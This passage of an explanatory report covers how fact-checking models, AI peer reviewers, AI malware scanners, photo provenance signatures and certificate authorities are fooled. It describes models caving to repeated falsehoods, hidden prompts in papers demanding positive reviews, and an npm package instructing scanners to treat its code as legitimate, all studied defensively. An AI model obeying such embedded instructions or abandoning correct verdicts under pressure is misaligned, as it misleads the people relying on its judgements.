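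Vagueness was the most effective technique for getting false claims endorsed. Even when given the correct evidence, RoBERTa accepted 38% of the vague false claims in FEVER and 15% of those in FEVEROUS. In one example, it rejected a claim that a plover's eggs take 50 days to hatch, but accepted the claim when "50 days" was changed to "approximately one and a half months". Both versions contradict the evidence, which put the time at about 30 days.

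Vague wording also disrupted the search. Leite and colleagues measured how much of the correct evidence appeared among the first five results. For vague claims, this fell by 54 percentage points with a keyword search and by 44 with a search that compares meanings. Repeating part of the claim reduced it by only six and two points, yet RoBERTa endorsed about 17% of the false claims reworded this way. An operator could therefore fix the search and still have a verifier that endorses false claims. The researchers tested the search and the judgement separately, so nobody knows how often a whole pipeline would endorse the vague claims. A failed search might just as easily lead it to reach no verdict.

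Good evidence was the most effective defence in these tests, but it also increased the rejection of true claims. On FEVER, it cut the endorsement of false claims from 30.6% to 7.0% under a random technique, while the rejection of true claims rose from 21.7% to 39.2%.

Another possible defence is to have a model restate each claim neutrally before the verifier sees it. Leite and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their comparison attacks was a neutral paraphrase, which lowered the three models' accuracy with evidence by between 0.5 and 3.8 percentage points. That gives a rough idea of how much accuracy restating would lose on ordinary claims. Restating could remove a slogan or an appeal to patriotism, but it couldn't recover a date or name that the adversary had left out. When such a detail is missing, a verifier would do better to ask for it or decline to answer.

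### Repeating a claim until the model agrees

Users can sometimes get a verifier to abandon a correct answer by repeating a false claim. In a *Scientific Reports* paper, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona put 100 false statements to seven language models and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but affirmed 18 by the fiftieth repetition, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026). Overall, it affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

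In these cases, the models endorsed the false statement rather than merely leaving it uncorrected. All seven did worse on obscure topics, according to Kelley's *Study*, the university's summary. In a separate test with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies, but many of its replies were sarcastic, and graders had trouble agreeing on how to interpret them.

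All of these models are old, and the best and worst of them already differed greatly. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) also finds that the effects of repetition vary by model. Newer research still finds cases in which a little pressure changes a model's verdict. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a model switched from "acceptable" to "wrong" when the user added one sentence expressing some confidence that it was wrong.

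The simplest remedy is to judge each claim in a new conversation. In the Arizona experiments, four of the seven models corrected all their false answers when shown them again in a new conversation, though they had made few errors. Starting a new conversation would also discard any valid corrections the user had made earlier.

An operator could remove repeated claims from a long discussion before the verifier reads it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tests this on AI agents that schedule meetings through shared message boards. Hostile agents had repeatedly claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had believed them, the researchers asked the same question again, with and without the messages that had contributed most to the false answer. Removing those messages cut false answers from 58% to 2% and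 raised correct ones from 18% to 80%. Removing the same number of messages at random cut false answers only to 41%, and removing just the most important message cut them only to 50%.

The results are impressive, but the researchers already knew which answers were false. They also needed a second model to score the messages and more queries to test what happened without the messages. A verifier would have to decide which repeated claims to distrust before it knew the answer, and several honest witnesses may also make the same claim.

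A simpler measure is to tell the model that it may disagree. *When Helpfulness Backfires* asked models to write misinformation based on a false premise about medicines. The models knew the relevant drug names almost perfectly, but GPT-4o still complied with all 50 requests. When told it could refuse, it refused 31. The same permission made little difference to the Llama models.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

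Some peer reviewers now have a chatbot judge whether a research paper's results are sound, with or without permission. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI tools to give good reviews. The text was white or tiny, so people would overlook it but software would still extract it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review to follow, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

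Eighteen is probably an undercount because, as Lin points out, authors could hide instructions in the version they submit to a conference and delete them before posting the paper publicly.

A favourable AI review of a bad paper would endorse it, but Nikkei and Lin documented only attempts to obtain such reviews and did not show that any of these papers had benefited. Lin cites an experiment in which hidden instructions raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. A specific request may therefore offer more protection than "review this paper".

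Some authors defended their hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin replies that a trap could use a neutral instruction and need not benefit the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the excuse. ICML had banned reviewers from using AI to write their reviews in 2025, but its *Publication Ethics* still calls such text scientific misconduct and compares it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They did not reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away, but they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board.

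The next year, the organisers used hidden text themselves. They placed an invisible instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They caught 795 AI-assisted reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

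This was also an unusually large demonstration of how poorly AI models separate instructions from the material they are reviewing. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That rate doesn't measure how often a hidden instruction would produce a false endorsement, because this instruction was harmless and a model that inserts a phrase might still refuse to praise a bad paper.

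Hidden text should be easier to remove than misleading wording. Lin proposes comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. White text on a white page appears only in the extracted text, so a mismatch exposes it. Lin gives no error rates for this check, and it would probably raise some false alarms on equations and tables, which are hard to recognise from an image.

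It would also remove the traps that organisers set for reviewers. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used such traps in 2026, and they caused some confusion. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer converted his assigned papers to Word, which made the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had added the text, but withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper.

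A filter for hidden text cannot stop an author who manipulates the visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a shift from explicit commands to ordinary-looking changes in presentation, including rewrites that keep the meaning but change the review. It also cites controlled experiments in which AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to machine-written papers that contained no hidden instructions and reported no real experiments.

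Giving the AI review less influence over the decision can limit the damage. Lin reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began adding an AI-written review to every paper at its 2026 conference, but these reviews include no scores and people still decide what to accept.

### Messages to software scanners

Software developers download much of their code from public registries, and security companies now use language models to look for malicious packages. One package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, was disguised as an extension of a popular tool for finding coding errors. Koi Security, a company that scans such packages, found that the package contained an instruction to disregard prior knowledge and treat the code as legitimate and tested. The computer never executes this text, so its only plausible purpose was to influence an AI scanner.

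The package was uploaded in February 2024 and was still available in December 2025, with 18,988 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). Those downloads do not show that the message worked. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of the message, and neither company names a scanner that accepted the package, so the case is known only as an attempted capture.

Other attackers have had similar ideas since. In August 2026, Amazon warned that attackers were beginning to probe AI systems that examine code (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). The malware-scanning service VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills, add-ons that tell an AI agent how to do a task, for a series of posts that includes *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

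A scanner could delete comments and other unused text before the model reads the code. This would have removed the message in the npm package, but that message was also the clue that exposed the package. Koi's approach of treating any message to the scanner as a warning sign seems better, because honest developers rarely have a reason to write one. It would still produce some false alarms, for example on security tools that include such messages as test data.

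Skills are harder to check because they are mostly instructions to an AI model, so a scanner cannot treat every instruction as suspicious. It has to work out what each one would make an agent do, without obeying it. An operator can place the skill between markers and tell the scanner's model not to follow any instructions between them, but the ICML results suggest that many models would sometimes do so anyway. A stricter design would have the model answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the skill sends files to an outside address, and have an ordinary program decide the verdict from the answers. The skill's author could still influence the answers but could no longer tell the model which verdict to give.

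## Valid signatures on false images

A picture of something that never happened can carry a valid digital signature. Signed records of origin are still attractive for checking photographs, because checking a signature requires no language model, so planted web pages and clever wording cannot change the result. Several of the tools described earlier, including OpenAI's public checker, look for signed records called Content Credentials.

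### What a valid signature proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, publishes the standard. C2PA (2025) explained that a camera or editing program attaches a record of statements, called assertions, to the file. Two of these are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains a hash that ties the record to that file. The camera or program then signs the record with its private key.

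A validator, a program that checks credentials, recomputes the hash to see whether anyone has changed the picture since it was signed. It also checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from a certificate authority on the coalition's trust list.

A valid signature proves only that the holder of a recognised key signed this record for this file. The signer supplies the assertions, and the coalition acknowledges that validation doesn't show whether they are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and "fingerprints" that recognise near-copies of a file. Only 20 justified high confidence. Even then, the confidence was only that the file was the one the signer had signed and that nobody had altered the signer's statements.

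Viewers may conclude much more from a signature than it establishes. To trust the scene in a signed image, a viewer has to assume that the signer's record is accurate, that the camera was pointing at the scene itself and not at a picture of it, and that nobody staged it. Young and colleagues found general confusion about what these methods can do. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues complain that the standard's supporters have added to the confusion with promotional material that sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

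### A camera that signed someone else's picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that added Content Credentials, a first for the company. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness in their work". A week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

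He used the camera's multiple exposure feature, which blends several shots into one. The first shot can be a raw file that is already on the memory card. (A raw file holds the data from the sensor before the camera turns it into a finished picture.) Horshack had two Z6III cameras and had enabled credentials on only one of them. His own report, in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, gives the steps:

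1. He made a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack" and photographed it with the camera that had no credentials.
2. He moved the memory card to the other camera and chose the raw file as the first of two exposures.
3. He set the blending mode to "Light", put the lens cap on and took the second exposure, which was black.

In this mode, the camera compares the two exposures at each point and keeps the brighter value. A black frame is never brighter, so the result was the outside picture, which the camera signed as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that a public checker run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, then accepted the signature.

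Accounts differ on which raw files worked. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a file from any camera without credentials worked. Horshack reported only that the camera accepted any valid Z6III raw file, including one from a different Z6III. This restriction turned out to matter little, because by 12 September Horshack had written a program that converts an ordinary image into the Z6III's raw format. He used it to replace the contents of a file from his second camera with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and the first camera signed that too.

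The pug had a purple tint because Horshack had not finished the colour conversion, so this fake would have fooled few people. But he had already done the harder part, and only ordinary image processing remained.

The camera wrongly recorded an outside file as its own exposure, but no part of the cryptography failed. The key was genuine, the hash matched the file and the signature was valid. In the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025), Horshack himself wrote that the core of C2PA was not compromised, though he doubted that the camera protected its private key well enough.

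The standard already had a way to avoid this. A record can list "ingredients", the files that went into a picture, and the results of checking any credentials they carried. If the camera had listed the raw file as an ingredient without credentials, a viewer could have seen that part of the picture came from elsewhere. As a simpler fix, PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse unsigned raw files in this mode or leave multiple exposures unsigned.

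Until Nikon fixed the fault, a forger with a Z6III could get a valid signature as reliably as an honest photographer, so checking the signature would not have helped someone who suspected a forgery.

### Revoking certificates that validators did not check

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service within about a day. Its notice, in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), gave no details of the fault. Photographers could no longer get new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. A camera would lose its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, and a forger would have had no reason to connect.

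On 19 September, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, in which Nikon told photographers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials along with any forgers, because the signatures did not distinguish real Z6III photographs from those made with Horshack's method.

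Even this didn't stop validators from accepting the fakes. The developers of the standard's software had written code to check for revoked certificates, but the available validation tools did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to make the check automatic. He defended Nikon, saying it had done everything it could.

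The problem lasted well beyond September. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues checked an AI image signed by a Z6III. Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's forced checks were already failing in September. The earlier date also fits their "over six months" better, since they published their summary in April 2026.

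The coalition recommends a different safeguard, in which the signer stores in the record proof that its certificate was in good standing when it signed. This would not have exposed Horshack's pictures, because the certificate was in good standing when his camera signed them. Nikon withdrew it only after learning of the fault. To catch such a fake, a validator has to check the certificate's status again when someone examines the picture. Web browsers have long had trouble with the same kind of check.

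Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), and Nikon does not appear to have restarted it since.

### Weaknesses in the standard

The multiple exposure fault was Nikon's own mistake, but the standard itself makes revocation checks optional. Golaszewski and colleagues, from the US National Security Agency, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, looked for other gaps in version 2.2 of the standard. They put sample files through several public validators and tested Google's Pixel 10 phone. They also did a formal analysis, describing each party's steps mathematically to work out what an attacker could change without either party noticing.

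The analysis found that the signer and the validator reliably agree on the assertions, but not on the trusted timestamp. To obtain one, the signer sends its finished signature to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the time and signs the result. Because the timestamp is created after the signature, nothing in the signed record refers to it. An attacker can therefore replace it with another, and the validator will show the new date without a warning. An honest authority stamps only the present time, so the easiest forgery is presumably a later date, which could make an old photograph look as though it came from a current war.

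Part of this flexibility is deliberate. A camera without an internet connection cannot reach a timestamp authority, so the standard lets someone add a timestamp later. The team proposes putting evidence of the time inside the signed data, where an attacker couldn't replace it without breaking the signature.

Another weakness comes from parts of the file that the hash leaves out. The standard allows these exclusions so that, for example, a photographer can remove the location from a picture without invalidating its credentials. But this also lets someone replace the location without detection. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS position in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false position without detecting the change. They recommend extra signatures to allow removal while protecting the rest.

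Validators also contradicted one another in other tests, including on whether AI had generated a picture. One reason is that the record doesn't include the version of the standard it follows, and the standard lets validators ignore some badly formed fields. An adversary could exploit this by showing viewers whichever validator gives the most convenient result.

Some genuine files also fail verification. A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Expired certificates cause some of these failures. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so credentials on those records need to last at least that long. The coalition says a trusted timestamp can keep a record valid after its certificate expires, if somebody adds one in time.

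Golaszewski and colleagues consider three security goals essential and conclude that the standard achieves none of them, nor either of the two goals its developers claim for it. In a talk two months earlier, however, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) said that the standard did achieve its limited goal of making changes to the assertions detectable. The two conclusions are compatible if the milder one assumes that the signing key is safe. An attacker with a compromised key can sign any assertions if the validator doesn't check for revocation. For an ordinary photograph from a camera that nobody has tampered with, the milder conclusion is probably more useful.

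### What certification adds

The coalition also certifies products through a conformance program, which it describes as a way to hold manufacturers accountable. Manufacturers must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products follow the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues counter that the program includes no technical review. Certification rests mainly on the manufacturers' own reports, nobody examines the source code, and the program sets no security requirements for validators.

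*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) announced that the Pixel 10's camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest the program defined. The levels cover matters such as the security of the signing key and of the device's software. Even the highest level does not guarantee that the signature protects every detail a validator displays, as the altered GPS position showed.

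The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, include some of the changes the team suggested. Young and colleagues note that under version 2.3 a certificate can also indicate how secure the device was when it signed a picture offline. Version 2.4, which followed in April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

The coalition does not seem to have replied publicly to the 2026 study. In September 2025, it told earlier critics that its type of certificate has worked for 30 years in browsers and PDF documents, and that a standard cannot guarantee that every company implements it correctly. This defence is reasonable for Nikon's multiple exposure fault, but it doesn't answer the criticism about revocation, because a validator can conform to the standard without ever checking whether a certificate has been withdrawn.

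Those checks were made optional for privacy reasons. The standard permits only one method, in which the validator queries the certificate authority about a particular certificate, and the query can reveal that someone is examining that signer's work. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which the standard forbids. With that list, a validator could check a picture without revealing which one.

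Skipping the check also seems to gain little privacy for people who use public validation websites. Reviewing the study in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026) points out that sites which ask users to upload a picture receive the whole file, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a validator that ran on the user's own device contacted a server once a minute while in use.

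### Making a genuine photograph look synthetic

An adversary can also use these tools to discredit a real photograph, and the easiest way requires no forgery. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who opens a genuine picture in an AI editing tool and changes a trivial detail. The tool adds its watermark, as it should, and a detector that reads only the watermark may then report that the whole picture is synthetic. A better validator would read the full credentials and show the original beside the edited area, so that viewers could judge whether the change mattered. The scenario is hypothetical, and nobody knows how many viewers would look closely enough to make that judgment.

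A more direct method is to copy an AI watermark onto a photograph that no AI tool has touched. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that demonstrated this against open-source watermarking tools, but gives no success rate.

A detector would almost never find a watermark in an unmarked photograph by chance. In their own experiments, the researchers used Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides 256 bits in the picture, and counted the watermark as present if about three-quarters of the bits matched. If the bits read from an unmarked photograph behave like coin tosses, the probability of at least 192 matches is below one in a hundred trillion. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the watermark is there, but a watermark, like a signature, doesn't show how it got there.

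The experiments tested the opposite deception, passing off AI images as human work. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 AI images, added the watermark and signed them with a record that mentioned only editing in a photo program. The standard permits this because it does not require signers to disclose the use of AI. The valid signature supported a human origin, while the detectable watermark indicated AI. A program that compared the two results correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including versions that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded as a screenshot would.

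The perfect score came in easy conditions, since the researchers had added the watermarks themselves and no attacker tried to remove them. They also signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, which would not be on the coalition's trust list, so a strict validator would have reported an unknown signer. But an adversary could avoid this by using an editing program with a recognised certificate.

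Comparing the two signals is still sensible, but it could help someone discredit a genuine photograph. Adding a watermark changes the pixels and breaks the camera's hash, so the attacker would have to sign the altered file again with editing software. The file would then have both a valid record of ordinary editing and an AI watermark, the combination that the checking program classifies as fake. A photographer who had kept the original could show that its credentials still validate, but by then the altered copy might have spread much further.

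### Signing closer to the sensor

In the Nikon forgery, the false picture entered the camera before signing and the camera signed it correctly, so stronger cryptography would not have prevented it. Manufacturers have to secure every step from light reaching the sensor to the signature. This is harder in a camera than in a data centre, where administrators protect the signing system from outsiders, because the adversary may own the camera, as Horshack did, and can experiment with it for as long as necessary. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high confidence, and that manufacturers need to build a protected area into the hardware for these steps.

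Apple took a step in this direction in September 2026 with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result. If the design works as intended, no one can insert an outside raw file before the first signature.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature but sees unanswered questions. He and his colleagues at the human rights organisation WITNESS began building similar tools about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Proof that a picture came from a camera can be valuable to someone whose real footage is dismissed in this way, even if it doesn't settle what the picture shows.

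Apple promises that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Developers quickly objected that the camera can be pointed at a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). An adversary could display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor, photograph it and obtain a genuine signature without tampering with the phone.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this problem for still photographs by recording information that Sony can use to check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. A forger would have to build or stage a physical scene to get past a reliable check. But people were staging photographs long before AI, and neither the depth information nor the signature shows whether the people in a picture are actors.

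## How certificate authorities were made to vouch for impostors

Like Nikon's camera, a certificate authority (CA) can put a valid signature on a false statement. Before a CA issues a certificate, somebody checks who the applicant is, staff handle the order and a server applies the CA's private key. Some CAs leave part of the checking to partners. Attackers have exploited each of these parts. In 2011, an intruder took over the signing servers at the Dutch CA DigiNotar, and an attacker used the account of a Comodo partner. In April 2026, an attacker obtained certificates through DigiCert's support desk. A criminal group called Fox Tempest passed Microsoft's identity checks, very likely with stolen identities, until Microsoft disrupted it in May 2026. None of these attackers is known to have broken the cryptography or copied a CA's private key.

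### DigiNotar's signing servers

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for ordinary websites and for government services such as vehicle and property registration. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in at DigiNotar for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip*. They worked for Fox-IT, the security company DigiNotar had called in.

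On 17 June 2011, an intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which were running outdated software with known weaknesses. The intruder then moved to a database server in the office network and reached the CA servers by 1 July. The CA servers were physically protected by several locked doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad, but they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, called that password easy to guess by brute force.

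Normally, two people had to approve a request before the CA software would sign it. The intruder avoided this step by giving the software commands directly. After eight days of experiments, they produced the first false certificate on 10 July, and by midnight they had 283. Further batches on 18 and 20 July brought the known total to 531. The certificates named Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA, among others.

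DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its customer records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately exposed the false certificates. According to Prins, the company revoked 128 that day, 129 more by 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It also hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the incident, but it had not told the public.

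The CA had overlooked one certificate, valid for all of Google's sites, because its database had no record of it. Fox-IT later recovered the certificate's serial number from a deleted file. From 4 August, attackers used the certificate against large numbers of people in Iran. They diverted people trying to reach Google to a fake copy of the site, probably by planting false entries in the directories that translate web addresses into network locations. The certificate made the fake site look genuine to the browser, so the attackers could collect passwords and read private email.

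Many browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid. DigiNotar's status service returned "good" for any serial number that it had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of, as the technical standard prescribed. Between 30 July and 29 August, the service returned "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came through proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran could also have been using. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people can share an address or use several, and some older browsers never checked.

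A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack on 28 August, 49 days after the intruder created the certificate. Google Chrome had blocked the site, and the user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. Chrome makes an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it did not rely on DigiNotar alone. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

On 1 September, following Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule for its status service so that it returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's records. For software that checked the service, this blocked false certificates that nobody had found yet, but it would not have blocked one that copied the serial number of a genuine certificate.

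### Why every DigiNotar certificate became suspect

Fox-IT then had to find out which certificates people could still trust. It could not fully rely on the logs, because the logging program ran on the same servers that the intruder controlled. The intruder had full administrative rights and had deleted or altered database records. A suspicious entry in such a log is some evidence that something happened, but the absence of suspicious entries shows very little, because the intruder could have removed them.

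The logs of the server that issued government certificates contained no trace of a false certificate, but the logging program had been off for eight hours on 2 July, presumably because the intruder had stopped it. The CA software could check its log files for tampering, and only two files failed, neither from this server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that the intruder could have copied the database and logs, issued certificates and then put the old copies back. The restored logs would be consistent but contain no record of what had happened in between.

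Even the 531 known false certificates were noticed mainly because the names on them were conspicuous. A Dutch CA had no reason to issue 25 certificates for the CIA's website, but a false certificate in an ordinary customer's name would have attracted no attention. For 198 of the 531, the investigators found a log entry but no certificate. The log did not record serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke certificates.

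The investigators also looked for evidence that the intruder could not have altered. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate security device, and a key worked only after an employee had inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. If a card had stayed out of the device throughout the break-in, its key could not have signed anything. But DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the cards, and the device deleted its own logs whenever it was switched off. Many of the keys had certainly been active, and therefore available to the intruder, because the software used them to sign regular lists of revoked certificates.

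The one exception was the certificates used in shop payments. The intruder had broken into the server for those too, but could not have used its key without a smartcard, which DigiNotar reported had been in a vault the whole time. If that report was right, those certificates could be cleared even though the logs were not enough to clear them.

Any of the other certificates might have been forged, even those dated well before the break-in, because the CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different key. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any of them. The servers' databases held about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones, so the known forgeries made up less than half a percent.

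This uncertainty harmed DigiNotar's honest customers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The government certificates remained in use until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some of its own for longer with extra precautions, presumably because it could not replace them quickly.

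### Comodo's partner

Comodo let some of its resellers check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011, an attacker got into one reseller's account, created a new user and ordered nine certificates. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists the names on them, including those of Yahoo's and Skype's login pages, Google's mail service and the site where Firefox users download add-ons. Comodo's own systems worked as intended and signed the orders, which came from an authorised partner's account.

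An internal check at Comodo caught the nine certificates almost immediately, and the company revoked them all. Comodo knows that the attacker received one of them, for Yahoo, but its status service already listed that certificate as revoked when somebody first tested it. Nobody has found evidence of a victim. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) cautions that attackers who controlled a network could have blocked requests to check a certificate's status, so the absence of such requests does not prove that nobody was attacked.

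Comodo told Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the next evening. Mozilla updated Firefox with a list of the bad certificates before it told the public on 22 March, because it feared that attackers who knew about the update would block it. It later called the delay "the wrong decision", since users could have protected themselves in the meantime.

The fault was that Comodo let the partner do too much alone. After trouble with another reseller some years earlier, Comodo had begun testing for itself whether applicants controlled the web address they named, but the test did not cover every reseller's orders. Markham (2011), in *Responses from Comodo*, puts its coverage at 91% and notes that the attacker claimed to have broken into three partners before finding a usable one. If 91% means the share of partners, an attacker picking them at random would need about 11 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.09). That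 would only slow down a determined attacker, who needs just one partner without the test.

Comodo could have prevented the incident with little effort. Smith (2011), in *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack*, suggested that Comodo do the address test itself every time. It could also have connected to each site named in an order, seen that Google and the others already had certificates from a different CA, and passed the order to a person. After the attack, Comodo took all checking away from its partners. It had known little about them, and Markham's correspondence shows that it was unaware of the program for ordering certificates that the attacker found on the reseller's server.

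Mozilla also complained that Comodo had used its root key, the top-level key that browsers trust directly, to sign the certificates ordered through the partner. If Comodo had used a separate subordinate key for each partner, browsers could have stopped trusting this partner without rejecting the sites of Comodo's other customers.

Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, but the person who claimed responsibility said they had acted alone. Four months later, the intruder at DigiNotar left a script containing the same Persian phrase that had appeared after the Comodo attack, which suggests that the intruder was the same person or an imitator.

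### DigiCert's support desk

On 2 April 2026, somebody posing as a customer opened a chat with the support team at DigiCert, one of the world's largest CAs. They sent a ZIP file that was supposed to contain a screenshot but held a Windows screensaver, which can run as a program. Security software blocked it four times. But support staff are expected to open what customers send, and the employee kept trying until the fifth attempt infected the computer, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*.

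DigiCert dealt with that machine the next day and thought the incident was over. On 4 April, the attacker infected a second support computer in the same way. That computer had no threat-detection software, so the first investigation missed it. Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* summarises the company's incident report, filed as bug 2033170 in Mozilla's public tracker.

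From there, the attacker entered a portal that shows support staff a customer's account as the customer sees it. The portal did not let its users place or manage orders, but it displayed the initialisation codes for orders that DigiCert had approved and not yet delivered. Anyone with a code could collect the certificate. DigiCert had assumed that only the customer would see the codes, so it had not protected them like passwords.

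These certificates were for signing software, and were of a kind that requires a more thorough check of the company behind it. DigiCert had already approved the customers, and the attacker collected certificates in their names. Some were then used to sign Zhong Stealer, malware that Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* links to cryptocurrency theft. This harmed the people who installed the malware and the companies whose names it carried. heise's *After malware attack* lists Lenovo, Shuttle and Palit among the affected customers, but the list seems to include certificates that DigiCert revoked only as a precaution, so it does not show whose names the attacker used.

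DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It tied 27 to the attacker and revoked the other 33 because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. Outsiders identified 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert's own investigation found the other 16. The company backdated each revocation to the day the certificate was issued, so that it would cover everything the attacker had signed.

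According to VPNCentral's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates used to sign Zhong Stealer*, the first outside report arrived on 5 April, one day after the second infection. DigiCert did not find the infected computer until 14 April, after a researcher had pointed out the pattern. It revoked the last certificate on 17 April. In its incident report, DigiCert admits that it was lucky and that without the researcher the theft might still have been going on.

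DigiCert told its customers much less. Its statement to them, *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), mentioned "a limited number" of wrongly issued certificates, which the company had "quickly revoked". The public knows about the support portal, the unprotected codes and the missed computer because DigiCert also filed a detailed report where other CAs and browser makers would read it.

### Fox Tempest and Microsoft's identity checks

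Fox Tempest applied for certificates through Artifact Signing, a Microsoft cloud service that lets developers sign their software, so it did not need to break into a CA. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Microsoft believes the group "very likely" used the stolen identities of people or firms in the United States and Canada. The group set up hundreds of accounts and obtained over a thousand certificates.

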